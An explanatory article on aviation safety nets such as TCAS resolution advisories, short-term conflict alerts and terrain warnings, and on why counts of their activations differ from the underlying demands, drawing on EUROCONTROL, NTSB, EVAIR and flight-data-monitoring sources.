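# Counting collision-avoidance and terrain-warning activations in aviation

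## Aviation's last-line alerts and what counts as a demand on them

Airliners and air traffic control centres have automatic systems that warn of an imminent collision between two aircraft or between an aircraft and the ground. People in aviation call these systems safety nets because they are meant for moments when the ordinary means of keeping aircraft out of danger seem to have failed. An activation is any alert that a safety net issues, whatever the cause. Airlines, regulators and air traffic services count activations because collisions are too rare to show, from one year to the next, whether the ordinary protections are getting better or worse.

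A count of activations includes alerts that nobody needed and misses occasions when an alert was needed but didn't sound. To measure how often the ordinary protections fail, analysts need the number of demands, meaning occasions on which those protections have failed and people need the safety net, whether or not it activates. No instrument records demands, so analysts have to infer them from activations and other evidence, which requires knowing what each alert responds to. Developers of AI systems have the same difficulty when they count how often a classifier blocks a model's output.

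### The layers that keep aircraft apart

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for civil aviation, divides the prevention of midair collisions into three layers: strategic conflict management, separation provision and collision avoidance. EUROCONTROL, the intergovernmental body that coordinates European air traffic management, lists them in that order in its handbook, the *ACAS Guide* (2025).

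In strategic conflict management, designers lay out airspace and routes to keep streams of traffic apart, and flow managers limit how many aircraft enter a piece of airspace so that its controllers can handle the traffic. This planning leaves some conflicts in place, which controllers remove by separation. They watch the traffic on radar and give each crew a clearance, an instruction about route, heading or level, that keeps the aircraft at least a set minimum distance from any other. Two aircraft that come closer than the minimum have had a loss of separation, though they are still far from colliding. Collision avoidance is meant to recover the situation when planning and separation have failed to remove the risk.

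Two ground-based alerts support the controller at that stage. Short-term conflict alert (STCA) uses radar data to predict where aircraft will be in the near future, and it warns the controller when two of them are about to lose separation or have already lost it. The warning typically comes 90 to 120 seconds before they would be closest, according to the article *Ground-based safety nets*. Minimum safe altitude warning (MSAW) is meant to warn the controller of a growing risk of controlled flight into terrain, in which a crew flies a working aircraft into the ground, according to the European ATM Master Plan. For either alert to have an effect, the controller has to look, decide and speak to the crew, and the crew has to act.

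On board, pilots look out of the window, and two systems warn them directly. TCAS II, the equipment most airliners carry to meet the ICAO standard called ACAS II, tracks other aircraft and can instruct pilots to climb or descend. A terrain warning system alerts them to ground ahead or below. EUROCONTROL lists "providence" as the last thing that can prevent a collision. Two aircraft that have lost every protection may still miss each other by chance.

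EUROCONTROL's *Safety Nets* (2017), a guide for air traffic service providers, states that ground-based nets give up to two minutes of warning and airborne nets up to about 40 seconds, but that after a sudden manoeuvre the two can alert at about the same time or in an unexpected order. This contradicts the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA, 2022), which says that in normal operation the nets trigger "in cascade", the airborne net only when the controller and the ground-based nets have failed. The 2025 handbook explains why the order can vary. STCA, a ground-based net, should alert at least 30 seconds before the first TCAS order, but it sometimes alerts after it. Ground surveillance updates every 4 to 10 seconds, while TCAS updates every second. TCAS has its own aircraft's altitude to the nearest foot, while STCA works from reports in steps of 25 or 100 feet. TCAS logic is the same everywhere,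 but each service provider tunes its own STCA.

EUROCONTROL's account is the better guide to what a recorded alert means. The FAA's is a fair account of the intention, but an analyst who took it literally would read every TCAS order as proof that the ground alert had failed.

### How TCAS times an alert

In 1956, John Morrel of the Bendix Aviation Corporation proposed the idea behind TCAS, which was to base a collision alarm on the time left before a collision rather than on distance. Manufacturers built prototypes in the late 1960s and early 1970s. The prototypes worked in staged encounters, but engineers concluded that in ordinary airline flying they would produce so many unnecessary alarms around busy airports that crews would stop believing them. Since then, designers of the alerting logic have had to balance early warnings against unnecessary ones.

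TCAS II interrogates the transponders of nearby aircraft by radio. It works out the distance, or range, to each aircraft from the delay of the reply, which also carries that aircraft's altitude. The system repeats this about once a second, so it can also measure how fast the range is shrinking. Dividing the range by the closing speed gives the time left until the two aircraft are closest, assuming they are on a collision course.

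Two airliners flying towards each other with a closing speed of 960 knots, or 960 nautical miles (NM) an hour, get 0.267 NM closer every second. At a range of 8 NM, they would meet in 30 seconds. A light aircraft at the same range with a closing speed of 240 knots would be two minutes away, so a fixed alarm distance would not suit both cases.

TCAS compares this time with two thresholds. At the longer one it issues a traffic advisory (TA), a prompt for the crew to look for the other aircraft (the intruder) and be ready. At the shorter one it can issue a resolution advisory (RA), an instruction to climb, descend or limit vertical speed. Crews do not report TAs to controllers and aircraft do not transmit them to the ground, so counts made outside the aircraft are nearly always counts of RAs.

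Both thresholds increase with altitude. The values below come from EUROCONTROL's handbook. A flight level (FL) is an altitude in hundreds of feet on a standard pressure setting, so FL200 is roughly 20,000 feet.

| Own altitude | TA time (s) | RA time (s) | RA range parameter (NM) | RA vertical threshold (ft) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 ft above ground | 20 | no RA | no RA | no RA |
| 1,000–2,350 ft above ground | 25 | 15 | 0.20 | 600 |
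| 2,350 ft above ground to FL50 | 30 | 20 | 0.35 | 600 |
| FL50–FL100 | 40 | 25 | 0.55 | 600 |
| FL100–FL200 | 45 | 30 | 0.80 | 600 |
| FL200–FL420 | 48 | 35 | 1.10 | 700 |
| Above FL420 | 48 | 35 | 1.10 | 800 |

If the two airliners in the example met at FL150, where the RA threshold is 30 seconds, they would therefore reach the TA threshold at 12 NM and the RA threshold at 8 NM. At FL250, where the RA threshold is 35 seconds, the RA could come at 9.3 NM. So the same approach can count as an activation at one altitude but not yet at another.

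Plain division fails when one aircraft drifts slowly towards another. At a closing speed of 60 knots, 30 seconds corresponds to half a nautical mile, and a small turn by either aircraft could use that up almost at once. TCAS corrects for this with the range parameter in the table, which engineers call DMOD. Before dividing, it subtracts DMOD squared over the range:

modified time = (range − DMOD² ÷ range) ÷ closing speed

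The correction hardly matters for the airliners at FL150, because it subtracts only 0.08 NM from the 8 NM range and reduces the time from 30 seconds to 29.7. It matters much more for the slow drift, where the modified time falls to 30 seconds at about 1.1 NM instead of 0.5 NM. Inside 0.8 NM, the corrected range is zero or less, so a converging aircraft satisfies the test however slowly it closes.

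An intruder that passes the range test must normally also pass an altitude test in the same one-second cycle. It passes if it is already within the vertical threshold or if the two aircraft will reach the same altitude within a set time. Suppose an aircraft near FL150 is climbing at 3,000 feet a minute towards another that is flying level 1,400 feet above it. They will be at the same altitude in 28 seconds. The climbing aircraft uses a 30-second threshold, so its altitude test is met. The level aircraft uses a 22-second threshold in this band, so its test is not yet met. The designers made the level aircraft's threshold shorter so that the climbing aircraft would usually alert first. If the climbing aircraft's crew responds promptly, the level aircraft may never get an RA. EUROCONTROL reports that in encounters involving TCAS aircraft, only one of the pair received an RA in 80% of cases and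 both did in 16%. The number of RAs is therefore not quite the same as the number of encounters.

Once both tests pass, TCAS models a climb and a descent at 1,500 feet a minute, each starting after a five-second pilot reaction, and normally picks the direction that gives more vertical distance. It then chooses the mildest instruction that gives an adequate gap, between 300 and 700 feet depending on altitude. If the intruder also has TCAS, the two units exchange messages so that one aircraft does not climb into the other. The target gap is smaller than the 1,000 feet that controllers commonly keep vertically between aircraft, so a crew can follow an RA perfectly and still lose separation.

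The reverse is more common. In Europe, over two-thirds of RAs come when no separation minimum has yet been broken. In the example, the two airliners are 30 seconds from meeting but still 8 NM apart, more than the 5 NM that is a common en-route radar minimum. TCAS has no data on either crew's clearance or on what the autopilot will do next, so it can issue an RA to aircraft that are about to level off safely at adjacent levels. A filter suppresses the RA when TCAS reliably estimates that the aircraft will pass well clear horizontally, but the filter switches off as soon as either aircraft manoeuvres.

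Given the same inputs, TCAS II always produces the same output, but its successor may produce a different one. European authorities approved that successor, ACAS Xa, in March 2025. It replaces TCAS II's fixed rules with a lookup table that its designers optimised against a probabilistic model of the airspace. Each system alerts in some encounters where the other would not. As airlines adopt ACAS Xa, the number of RAs can therefore change even if traffic is separated just as well as before.

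### Where TCAS stays silent by design

Near the ground an order to descend could be worse than the danger it answers, and any order can distract a crew during take-off or landing. TCAS therefore withholds alerts below set heights above the ground, its inhibit altitudes:

- an RA to increase a descent, below 1,550 feet
- an RA to descend, below 1,100 feet
- every RA, below 1,000 feet
- the spoken part of a TA, below 500 feet

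Each figure is 100 feet higher for a climbing aircraft and 100 feet lower for a descending one, so that the system does not switch on and off repeatedly over hilly ground. A descending aircraft therefore gets no RAs below 900 feet. An RA in progress when the aircraft reaches that height turns into a silent TA, and the crew does not hear the "clear of conflict" message that normally ends an RA. An inhibit of this kind was in force in the collision over Washington in January 2025.

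Terrain, wind shear and stall warnings take priority over a TCAS RA in the cockpit. When a terrain or wind shear warning sounds, TCAS drops any current RA and issues no new one until 10 seconds after the warning stops. TCAS also cannot detect an aircraft without a working transponder, and it cannot issue an RA against one that does not report its altitude.

### Terrain warnings

The first ground proximity warning systems (GPWS) relied on a radio altimeter, which measures the aircraft's height above whatever is directly beneath it. They combined that height with a few other readings and warned in several situations, which manufacturers call modes: a high rate of descent close to the ground, ground rising quickly beneath the aircraft, loss of height after take-off, flying low without the landing gear down or the flaps set, and dropping below the radio beam that guides an aircraft down to the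 runway.

An instrument that measures distance straight down gives little warning of a mountainside ahead, which the US National Business Aviation Association (NBAA) calls the system's "blind spot". The older modes also treated a steady descent with gear and flaps set for landing as normal, even if there was no runway underneath.

Enhanced GPWS, introduced in 1996, addressed both. It keeps the old modes and adds a stored terrain database and the aircraft's position from satellite navigation, according to the pilot guide from Honeywell, one of its manufacturers. Regulators call the broader class of equipment terrain awareness and warning systems (TAWS). *Terrain Avoidance and Warning System (TAWS)*, an entry in the online aviation safety encyclopedia SKYbrary, treats the two names as interchangeable in practice.

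According to Garmin's *Forward Looking Terrain Avoidance*, the look-ahead function in the company's equipment calculates a region ahead of, beside and below the aircraft, and alerts when that region meets terrain or an obstacle in the database. The region extends further ahead at higher ground speed and changes shape in a turn or a descent. It narrows as the aircraft approaches a runway, because every normal landing path meets the ground. A separate function, the terrain clearance floor, warns when an aircraft is too low for its distance from the nearest runway, even if it is set up for landing.

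The new functions alert earlier, but they can also fail in new ways. Unlike the radio-altimeter modes, the look-ahead function depends on the aircraft's position, and an error in that position or in the database can cause a false warning or a failure to warn of real terrain. EUROCONTROL lists false terrain warnings among the effects of jamming or spoofing of satellite navigation. Because a terrain warning suppresses RAs, a false one can prevent the crew from receiving an RA they need.

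### Activation and demand

Whether an alert sounded and whether anyone needed it are separate facts, and together they give four cases.

| | Alert sounded | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| Safety net needed (a demand) | needed alert | missed alert |
| Safety net not needed | nuisance alert or false alert | correct silence |

A nuisance alert occurs when the system works as designed but the situation was under control, such as when aircraft level off at adjacent flight levels. A false alert comes from wrong data or a fault, and the situation it reports does not exist. One example from EUROCONTROL's list of anomalies is the self-tracking RA, in which a TCAS unit mistakes its own aircraft for an intruder. A raw count does not distinguish between the two types, although false alerts call for a repair and nuisance alerts call for a change to the logic, the airspace or the way people fly.

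The arithmetic is short:

activations = needed alerts + nuisance alerts + false alerts

demands = needed alerts + missed alerts

A raw count adds up the left-hand column of the table, but the state of the upstream layers shows in the top row, and the two share only one cell. If an airline has 100 RAs in each of two years, with 20 of them needed in the first year and 40 in the second, its activation count is flat while the number of needed alerts has doubled. The count can also change when safety does not. Engineers have fed the controller's cleared flight level into some STCA systems so that the system predicts the most likely flight path, which removes alerts about aircraft that were always going to level off. This lowers the count without changing how safe the airspace is.

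Missed alerts are the hardest of the four to count, because there is no alert to record. On 29 September 2006 a Boeing 737 and an Embraer Legacy business jet, both carrying TCAS II, collided head-on over Mato Grosso in Brazil. The Legacy's transponder had stopped working without its crew noticing, so the Boeing's TCAS could not detect the Legacy, and the Legacy's own TCAS was on standby. All 154 people on the Boeing died. The encounter was clearly a demand, but it would have added nothing to a count of RAs. An encounter below the inhibit altitude belongs in the same cell, because the people on board needed an alert and did not get one, even though the equipment worked as designed.

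ICAO has written a test for whether an RA was needed. An RA is a nuisance unless, without ACAS, the aircraft would at some point have been less than 750 feet apart vertically and, at the same time, less than 2.0 NM apart horizontally (1.2 NM below FL100). This is difficult to apply because, if the crew followed the RA, the recorded flight path shows what happened with the manoeuvre, and an analyst has to reconstruct what would have happened without it. EUROCONTROL holds that nobody can do this during the event or shortly after, only later and from data, so pilots must follow every RA even if they suspect it is a nuisance.

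Two aircraft at FL300 that would have passed 3 NM and 500 feet apart have lost separation wherever the minimum is 5 NM or 1,000 feet, so an earlier safeguard has failed. Under ICAO's test, an RA between them is still a nuisance. That is reasonable for judging whether TCAS alerts too readily, but measuring how often controllers and crews lose separation would require a threshold at the separation minimum.

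The European figure of two-thirds describes the situation when the RA sounded. Some of those aircraft would have gone on to lose separation, or worse, without the RA, so the figure is not a nuisance rate either.

For ground-based nets, EUROCONTROL's *Explanatory Material on Ground Based Safety Nets* (2010), which contains the policy of its Safety Regulation Commission, treats an alert as a nuisance when the controller anticipated it, for instance because the alert settings do not fit the design of the airspace. Because this definition depends on what the controller expected and ICAO's depends on geometry, nuisance rates for STCA and TCAS measure different things, and comparing them would be misleading.

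### Why planners leave safety nets out of the sum

Under the rules, planners mostly cannot count TCAS or STCA in favour of a new route or radar when assessing whether it is safe enough, though the restrictions differ slightly between the two systems.

SKYbrary's *ACAS: Guidance for Controllers* (2025) reproduces the rule for TCAS from ICAO's procedures for air traffic services. Controllers must handle aircraft with TCAS exactly as they handle aircraft without it, and the way they prevent collisions and establish separation "shall exclude consideration of aircraft capabilities dependent on the TCAS equipment". So a controller may not let two aircraft pass closer together just because both have TCAS.

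Under the 2010 policy for ground-based safety nets, controllers should not rely on a net to provide separation, and designers should not rely on one as the only mitigation for a hazard, though it may be one of several. The explanatory text is stricter and at one point states that safety nets should not be used as mitigation at all. Under that text, service providers should show that the system stays tolerably safe when the nets fail or someone removes them. The policy does, however, let a provider take the nets into account when it works out the level of safety it has already achieved.

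EUROCONTROL gives several reasons. Safety nets work poorly in some conflict geometries. They share data with the rest of the system, so one fault can disable both a protection and its backup. A controller who reacts to a late alert may order a violent manoeuvre that injures people on board. EUROCONTROL dwells longest on risk compensation, the tendency of people who feel better protected to take less care. A busy controller may unintentionally come to rely on the alert, and a provider under pressure to handle more flights may let this happen.

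The exclusion also makes needed alerts worth counting. Because the upstream layers have to reach the tolerable level of collision risk without help from safety nets, a needed alert means that protections that were supposed to be sufficient were not. According to the 2017 guide, well-run safety nets cut the remaining risk by up to a factor of ten. If the full reduction applied and planners could rely on it, they could let the upstream layers run at ten times the tolerable risk and still meet the target on paper. Needed alerts would then be part of the plan and a sign that the safety nets were doing their share.

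The inference has limits. One needed alert does not show that a system has missed its target, because tolerable risk is not zero and a system that meets the target will still produce such alerts occasionally. The inference also assumes that people follow the rule. If controllers have begun to wait for STCA before they act, its alerts partly reflect that habit. EUROCONTROL evidently considers this possible, since it asks providers to record and analyse every occurrence that suggests someone has used a safety net to gain capacity or keep aircraft separated.

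An investigator also cannot tell from a needed alert alone which layer failed. The route may have brought two streams of traffic too close together, the controller may have issued a bad clearance, or a crew may have misheard a good one and climbed through its assigned level. All three can produce the same RA. The investigator needs radar recordings, flight data and accounts from the people involved to tell them apart.

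## What pilots and controllers report

Most published counts of resolution advisories (RAs) are based on written accounts by the people involved. Crews must follow an RA even when it contradicts their clearance. Under ICAO procedures, they then radio the controller, as soon as workload allows, to say they are departing from the clearance. The controller stops giving that aircraft instructions about its flight path until the crew reports that the conflict is over.

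This duty covers only RAs that take the aircraft off its clearance. RAs that instruct the pilot to climb or descend more slowly, or just to monitor vertical speed, normally do not. These made up 56% of the RAs that 13 European radars picked up in 2011, according to EUROCONTROL's *EVAIR Safety Bulletin N°9*, so controllers may hear nothing about more than half of all RAs.

After the flight, the crew can write a report for the airline's safety department, and the controller can write one for the air traffic service provider. In the European Union, Regulation 376/2014 governs these reports, and a companion regulation from 2015 lists the reportable events. Airlines and service providers can also pass their reports to EVAIR, EUROCONTROL's voluntary scheme. In the United States, some resolution advisories must also be reported directly to the accident investigators.

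### The American reporting rule

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is the independent agency that investigates transport accidents in the United States. Before 2010 it did not know how many RAs occurred and often heard about them second-hand, as Tom Haueter, then head of its aviation safety office, explained in the Flight Safety Foundation's *Declaration of Independence (Expanded Version)* (2011). The NTSB's *Notification and Reporting of Aircraft Accidents or Incidents and Overdue Aircraft* (2010) introduced a duty to report, in force from 8 March that year. Operators had to notify the agency immediately of an RA in either of two cases:

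- The aircraft was on an instrument flight plan, and following the RA was necessary to avert a substantial risk of collision.
- The aircraft was in Class A airspace, which in the United States runs from 18,000 feet to FL600.

The NTSB wanted to find encounters serious enough to investigate and to learn whether TCAS was working properly. It also wanted reports that did not come through the FAA, which both regulates aviation and runs American air traffic control. Government inspectors had repeatedly found that the FAA's system omitted or misclassified incidents.

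Five of the six commenters on the draft feared an unmanageable number of reports. The NTSB replied that if serious encounters were that common, that would itself be a safety problem. Five commenters also wanted the NTSB to use existing voluntary programmes, through which airlines share pilot reports and recorded flight data. The NTSB objected that these programmes remove identifying details, so investigators cannot use the data to examine a particular event. One commenter doubted that pilots would report without the protection such programmes offer. The NTSB answered that it presumed good faith and did not intend to use the reports to prompt enforcement action.

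In the first year the NTSB received about 950 reports. A retired controller sorted them, and about 260 seemed worth a closer look. Seven RAs from that year and two from the preceding months led to investigations. Haueter said the 260 events revealed no new trend and no places where RAs clustered. Operators had also reported many RAs that the rule did not cover, and he expected the number of reports to fall as the agency taught them which ones to report.

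The first investigation to reach a probable cause concerned a Boeing 737 and a Gulfstream II business jet that passed 1.04 NM and 300 feet apart over Maryland in March 2010. A controller had given the Gulfstream a heading and a descent that put it on a converging path. The NTSB also faulted the FAA for certifying a controller to work that sector without immediate supervision before correcting known weaknesses. A count of RAs would have included this event as a single unit, without its causes.

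The rule's first condition requires something close to a count of demands, but operators are badly placed to make the judgement it relies on. They must decide immediately whether there would have been a substantial risk of collision if the crew had ignored the RA. EUROCONTROL holds that nobody can know this so soon. The NTSB conceded that "substantial risk of collision" was "somewhat subjective". It said that an RA might indicate a serious risk if it reversed direction or called for the maximum vertical speed. An RA between aircraft on closely spaced parallel approaches need not be reported if there was no substantial risk.

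The Class A condition required no such judgement, which made it the better basis for a consistent count, but the NTSB later dropped it. In 2011 the agency proposed exempting Class A RAs that only told the crew to monitor vertical speed, because its investigators had found that these typically involved no collision risk (Federal Register, 2011). It never adopted that exemption. It later concluded that it could meet its safety objective without the Class A reports and removed the condition from February 2016 (Federal Register, 2015). This was reasonable for an agency looking for cases to investigate, but a chart of its notifications would probably show a drop in 2016 even if RAs were as frequent as before.

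### EUROCONTROL's voluntary series

EVAIR collects reports from airlines and air traffic service providers, with most coming from airlines. EUROCONTROL's *EVAIR Bulletin No 22* gives yearly rates for 2015 to 2019. *EVAIR Bulletin No 25*, which covers 2018 to 2022, gives a 2022 rate of 0.28 RAs per 10,000 flights, or about one for every 36,000 flights. It reports that this was 28% lower than in 2021, which implies a 2021 rate of about 0.39. For comparison, the last column below shows all EVAIR reports except those about satellite navigation outages. Its figures for 2021 and 2022 come from a presentation by Stankovic and Berz (2023), *GNSS & RWY safety*.

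| Year | RA reports per 10,000 flights | All reports except navigation outages, per 10,000 flights |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 0.50 | 3.94 |
| 2016 | 0.55 | 2.97 |
| 2017 | 0.53 | 3.23 |
| 2018 | 0.48 | 3.31 |
| 2019 | 0.42 | 2.77 |
| 2021 | about 0.39 | 1.64 |
| 2022 | 0.28 | 2.76 |

The table omits 2020, when the pandemic removed much of the traffic.

Dividing by flights corrects for the amount of traffic but not for people's readiness to report. EUROCONTROL switched from plain totals to rates in *EVAIR Safety Bulletin No 6* (2011), when just over 70 operators were contributing. More than 300 contributed between 2018 and 2022. A new contributor can raise or lower the rate, depending on how readily it reports, without any change in how controllers separate aircraft. The totals can also change sharply from year to year. EUROCONTROL received 27% fewer reports in 2013 than in 2012, after an increase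 the year before.

The series also records whether an RA was useful, meaning that there was or might have been a risk of collision, or unnecessary. In 2016 there were 0.06 reports of useful RAs and 0.20 reports of unnecessary ones per 10,000 flights. In 2019 there were 0.13 reports of useful RAs and 0.08 of unnecessary ones. Only about half of all RA reports were classified in each of those years, and less than a tenth in 2017, so the change may only reflect which reports were classified, rather than a rise in demands.

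Pilots also judge the usefulness of an RA differently from ICAO, which uses a geometric test. According to Bulletin 25, one reason pilots call an RA unnecessary is that the controller's instruction was sound and they had read it back correctly. In most such cases the aircraft was climbing or descending quickly towards its assigned level. ICAO recommends a vertical speed of 1,500 feet a minute or less for the last 1,000 feet.

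### The Swiss series

The Swiss Federal Office of Civil Aviation (BAZL) publishes a national series of reported RAs. BAZL's *Resolution advisories* (2025) describes the level as higher since 2022 than in earlier years and stable from 2022 to 2024. The commentary does not give the size of the increase or a denominator, so the Swiss level cannot be compared with the European rate. However, the Swiss level rose in 2022, while European reports per flight fell that year.

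BAZL suggests two possible explanations. More aircraft now carry transponders, and a zone in north-eastern Switzerland now requires aircraft to have them switched on. In *Resolution advisories* (2024), its commentary on the previous year's figures, BAZL called some of the possible causes positive developments.

The mechanism is plausible, although BAZL describes part of it loosely. More transponders let TCAS detect more aircraft. BAZL says they let the system react with greater sensitivity, but the alert thresholds do not depend on how many aircraft have transponders. When a light aircraft without a transponder passes dangerously close below an airliner, TCAS gives no warning, which is a missed alert. If the light aircraft had a transponder, the same encounter would produce an RA and perhaps a report. The count would go up although the number of demands stayed the same, and the airliner's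 crew would be safer.

A single change in equipment could also explain a series that rises once and then levels off, as could the return of traffic after the pandemic if the series is a plain count. BAZL could test its explanation by checking whether the extra RAs came mainly from the new zone and mainly involved light aircraft.

### What a written account adds

A recorder can show that two aircraft converged and that one of them climbed, but usually not what the controller had cleared them to do, what each crew thought the clearance was, or why somebody made a mistake. At Minneapolis in September 2010, an Airbus A320 and a Beech 99 cargo aircraft took off from parallel runways in poor weather. The Beech pilot had been told to turn left but delayed the turn for about 2 NM, which took him across the Airbus's path. The Airbus crew climbed at once in response to an RA and avoided a collision.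 Radar could show the late turn, but investigators needed other evidence to establish that the controller had assumed the Beech was already turning and had been distracted by another pilot's questions.

Across many reports, such details can show which earlier layer of protection is failing. Between 2018 and 2022, controllers' planning and judgement errors made up more than 80% of the mistakes that EVAIR linked to RAs. Some RAs followed call sign confusion, in which a crew acts on an instruction meant for a flight with a similar name. But the reports often lack important details, and in 66% of the RA reports EUROCONTROL could not tell whether the controller had given the crew information about the other aircraft.

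EUROCONTROL warns that reports rely on perception and memory unless the service provider checks them against radar and voice recordings. Bulletin 9 describes an encounter in which one aircraft flew between two others that controllers had cleared to levels 2,000 feet apart. All three received RAs. The crew of the middle aircraft reported that the lower aircraft had come within 500 feet, but the data pointed to the higher one.

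### What spoils reports as counts

People don't report every event. According to FlightGlobal, most of EVAIR's early reports came from pilots, which raised the worry that controllers at some service providers feared punishment by their employers or legal action. Airlines and regulators can also increase the numbers by asking for reports. The NTSB sent reminders to operators that had not reported, and EUROCONTROL invites crews and controllers to report drones whenever it can. An increase after such an appeal is weak evidence of how often the events occur.

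Some events also go unnoticed by everyone involved. About a minute after the RA at Minneapolis, the same controller gave the Beech a new heading that caused a second loss of separation, at 500 feet and 1.23 NM. Nobody reported it, and it was discovered only because the NTSB was already investigating the first. Crews can easily miss a close encounter when no alert sounds, though they can hardly overlook an RA.

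Crews' reports can mislead about where RAs happen as well as how many there are. Bulletin 9 compares crews' reports with automatic recordings of RAs. Most reported RAs occurred en route, while most recorded ones occurred in the busy airspace around airports. EUROCONTROL says that people tend to report the more significant events, and it recommends using the recordings to describe typical performance. An airline that relied on its crews' reports could focus on the wrong phase of flight.

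Bulletin 9 does not give a capture rate, the share of recorded RAs that somebody also reported. Dividing its two totals would not produce one, because they cover different sets of events. The reports came from more than 80 airlines and concerned events in 30 states. The recordings came from 13 radars belonging to two service providers, included military aircraft, and could log a single event up to seven times.

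### Do more reports mean worse separation?

For a given amount of traffic, the number of reports depends on two quantities:

reports per flight = RAs per flight × share of RAs that people report

If crews report 40% of RAs one year and 60% the next, reports rise by half even though the number of RAs stays the same. The NTSB rule clearly caused this kind of increase in its first year. It created a new duty to report, and about 950 notifications arrived, but investigators found much the same kinds of event as before. Someone who saw only the notifications could have concluded that American airspace had suddenly become dangerous.

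Better reporting does not explain why the rate of RA reports fell by 28% from 2021 to 2022 while the rate of all EVAIR reports except navigation outages rose by 68%. If people had become readier to report everything, RA reports should have risen too, unless RAs had become much rarer. They may have, but EUROCONTROL also introduced a new database with different categories in 2021/22, and says the change prevented it from continuing its series on mistakes. The 28% fall is therefore weak evidence that separation improved.

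Bulletin 25 also compares reports of go-arounds, in which a crew abandons a landing and climbs away. EVAIR recorded more of them in 2022 than in 2021, while the International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, recorded fewer in its global data. EUROCONTROL suggests that the trends differ because the two groups of contributors have different reporting cultures.

EUROCONTROL also believes that feedback encourages people to report. The average time to return investigation results fell from 67 days in 2015 to 16 in 2019. The rate of all reports rose over those years, but only because of reports of navigation outages. Excluding those reports, the rate fell, as did the rate of RA reports, so if faster feedback encouraged people to report such events, something else outweighed it.

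Severity can help show whether a rise in reports reflects better reporting or worsening separation. People already tend to report the worst events, so better reporting should add mostly minor ones and lower the serious share. If separation is getting worse, the number of serious reports should rise too. This test only works if analysts judge severity from measured distances, because crews' descriptions can change along with their willingness to report.

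Analysts could also follow the same airlines for several years, so that new contributors do not affect the rate, and mark every rule or database change on the chart. The most useful addition would be automatic recordings from the same airspace and dates, with duplicates removed. If reports rose while recorded RAs stayed level, the increase would come from reporting. If both rose, analysts would still need radar measurements of losses of separation and a record of how many aircraft carried transponders, because an increase in transponders, the Swiss explanation, would raise both counts without any change in separation.

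## Counting resolution advisories in recorded flight data

On most airliners, flight recorders log whether TCAS issued an RA, which type it was and how long it lasted, so an airline that analyses the recordings can count RAs without relying on crew reports. Airlines call such analysis flight data monitoring (FDM), or flight operational quality assurance in the United States. EU law requires an FDM programme for aeroplanes with a maximum take-off mass above 27,000 kg. The programme must be non-punitive and protect the sources of the data.

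Much of the practical guidance comes from the European Operators Flight Data Monitoring forum (EOFDM), a voluntary group of airlines, regulators, researchers and software vendors. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) promotes the forum's documents as good practice, but they are not binding.

### From the recorder to a rate

Airlines mostly use data from a quick-access recorder because the crash-protected flight data recorder is hard to reach on some aircraft and usually keeps no more than 25 hours of data. Software decodes the recording into continuous parameters, such as altitude and vertical speed, and discrete ones, such as whether the autopilot is on. For RAs, EOFDM's *Guidance for the Implementation of Flight Data Monitoring Precursors* (2022) recommends recording every TCAS mode, the aircraft's position, and the status of the autopilot and the flight director, which shows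 pilots how to steer. Two aircraft of the same model can store their data in different layouts, so software that reads RAs correctly on one may misread them on the other.

An algorithm then searches each flight for the RA signal and saves a snapshot of other parameters from that moment. Analysts can require the signal to persist for a set time, so that a momentary spike in the data does not count as an event, according to EOFDM's *Flight Data Monitoring Analysis Techniques and Principles* (2021). But the shortest RAs last only five seconds. If the recorder samples the signal every four seconds, such an RA may appear in just one sample, and an algorithm that needs two samples in a row would miss it.

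Before using the algorithm, analysts should run it on flights with RAs already known, usually from crew reports, to see how many it misses. Then they should run it on a week or a month of ordinary flights to see how often it falsely detects RAs, and extend the test to more aircraft types. A small airline may not have enough known RAs to test the algorithm properly.

Even when the algorithm is in routine use, an analyst marks each detection as valid or invalid. EOFDM recommends checking every detection of a severe, rare event. It uses the term "nuisance events" for invalid detections, which are mistakes by the monitoring software. The term is easily confused with nuisance alerts from TCAS, which are valid detections and stay in the count.

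The analyst then tries to find out what led to the RA. Flight data can show what an aircraft did but not why, and they do not fully show what happened in a close encounter between two aircraft, as EOFDM's *Breaking the Silos* (2024) points out. The analyst can get the other aircraft's track from air traffic control or private suppliers, and the clearance and the crew's intentions from the crew's report. To match these records to the flight data, the analyst needs a common identifier, such as the tail number with the departure date and time.

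Airlines can also check crew reports and recordings against each other. If a crew reports an RA that the algorithm did not find, the algorithm may be faulty. The recordings also reveal RAs that nobody reported, so the airline can calculate its reporting share, which it could not do from reports alone. For example, if an airline finds 20 valid RAs in its recordings and crews reported 12 of them, its reporting share is 60%.

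Finally, the analyst divides the count by exposure. EOFDM advises dividing by the number of flights analysed, because no airline recovers the data from every flight (EOFDM recommends at least 80%). Suppose an airline makes 20,000 flights in each of two years and has one RA per 1,000 flights in both. If it recovers 80% of the flights in the first year and 95% in the second, it will find about 16 RAs and then 19. Dividing by flights made would suggest a 19% increase, while dividing by flights analysed gives the same rate in both years.

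IATA and EUROCONTROL's *Performance Assessment of Pilot Compliance with Traffic Collision Avoidance System Advisories* (2022) recommends calculating RA rates both per flight hour and per leg (one flight from take-off to landing). RAs in European recordings cluster in the airspace around airports, so a flight twice as long is not twice as likely to have one. If an airline switched from one-hour to two-hour flights and still had the same number of RAs per flight, its rate per flight hour would halve.

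The same guidance gives figures from Flight Data eXchange (FDX), IATA's pool of event data from airlines. From January 2017 to October 2021 the pool recorded 2,434 RAs, excluding those on corporate jets. The rate was highest above 10,000 feet, at 0.180 per 1,000 flights, or 1.8 per 10,000. This is more than three times the highest yearly rate of reported RAs in EVAIR's series from 2015 to 2022, which was 0.55 per 10,000 flights at all altitudes. Unreported RAs probably account for part of the gap, but the two programmes have different contributors, so the ratio can't be used to calculate the share of RAs that are reported.

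### Other precursors of a midair collision

The resolution advisory (RA) is the only midair collision indicator in EASA's set of indicators based on flight data. EOFDM's 2022 guidance lists nine precursors, which are events or conditions that could lead to a collision.

| Code | Precursor | What flight data can show |
|---|---|---|
| MAC01 | Wrong altimeter setting, or a change of setting at the wrong height | Altitude and pressure setting, but analysts also need weather data |
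| MAC02 | Lateral deviation from the route | Position, but analysts also need the flight plan, charts or air traffic control data |
| MAC03 | Flight level bust (flying through the cleared level) | Altitude compared with the level the crew selected |
| MAC04 | High rate of climb or descent | Vertical speed in the last 1,000 feet before levelling off |
| MAC05 | Inadequate use of automation | Pitch and roll compared with the flight director's guidance |
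| MAC06 | Automatic altitude control off in airspace with reduced vertical separation | Autopilot disengaged above 20,000 feet |
| MAC07 | Last-minute change of departure or arrival route | No solid method yet |
| MAC08 | TCAS alerts | The alert, its location and the crew's response |
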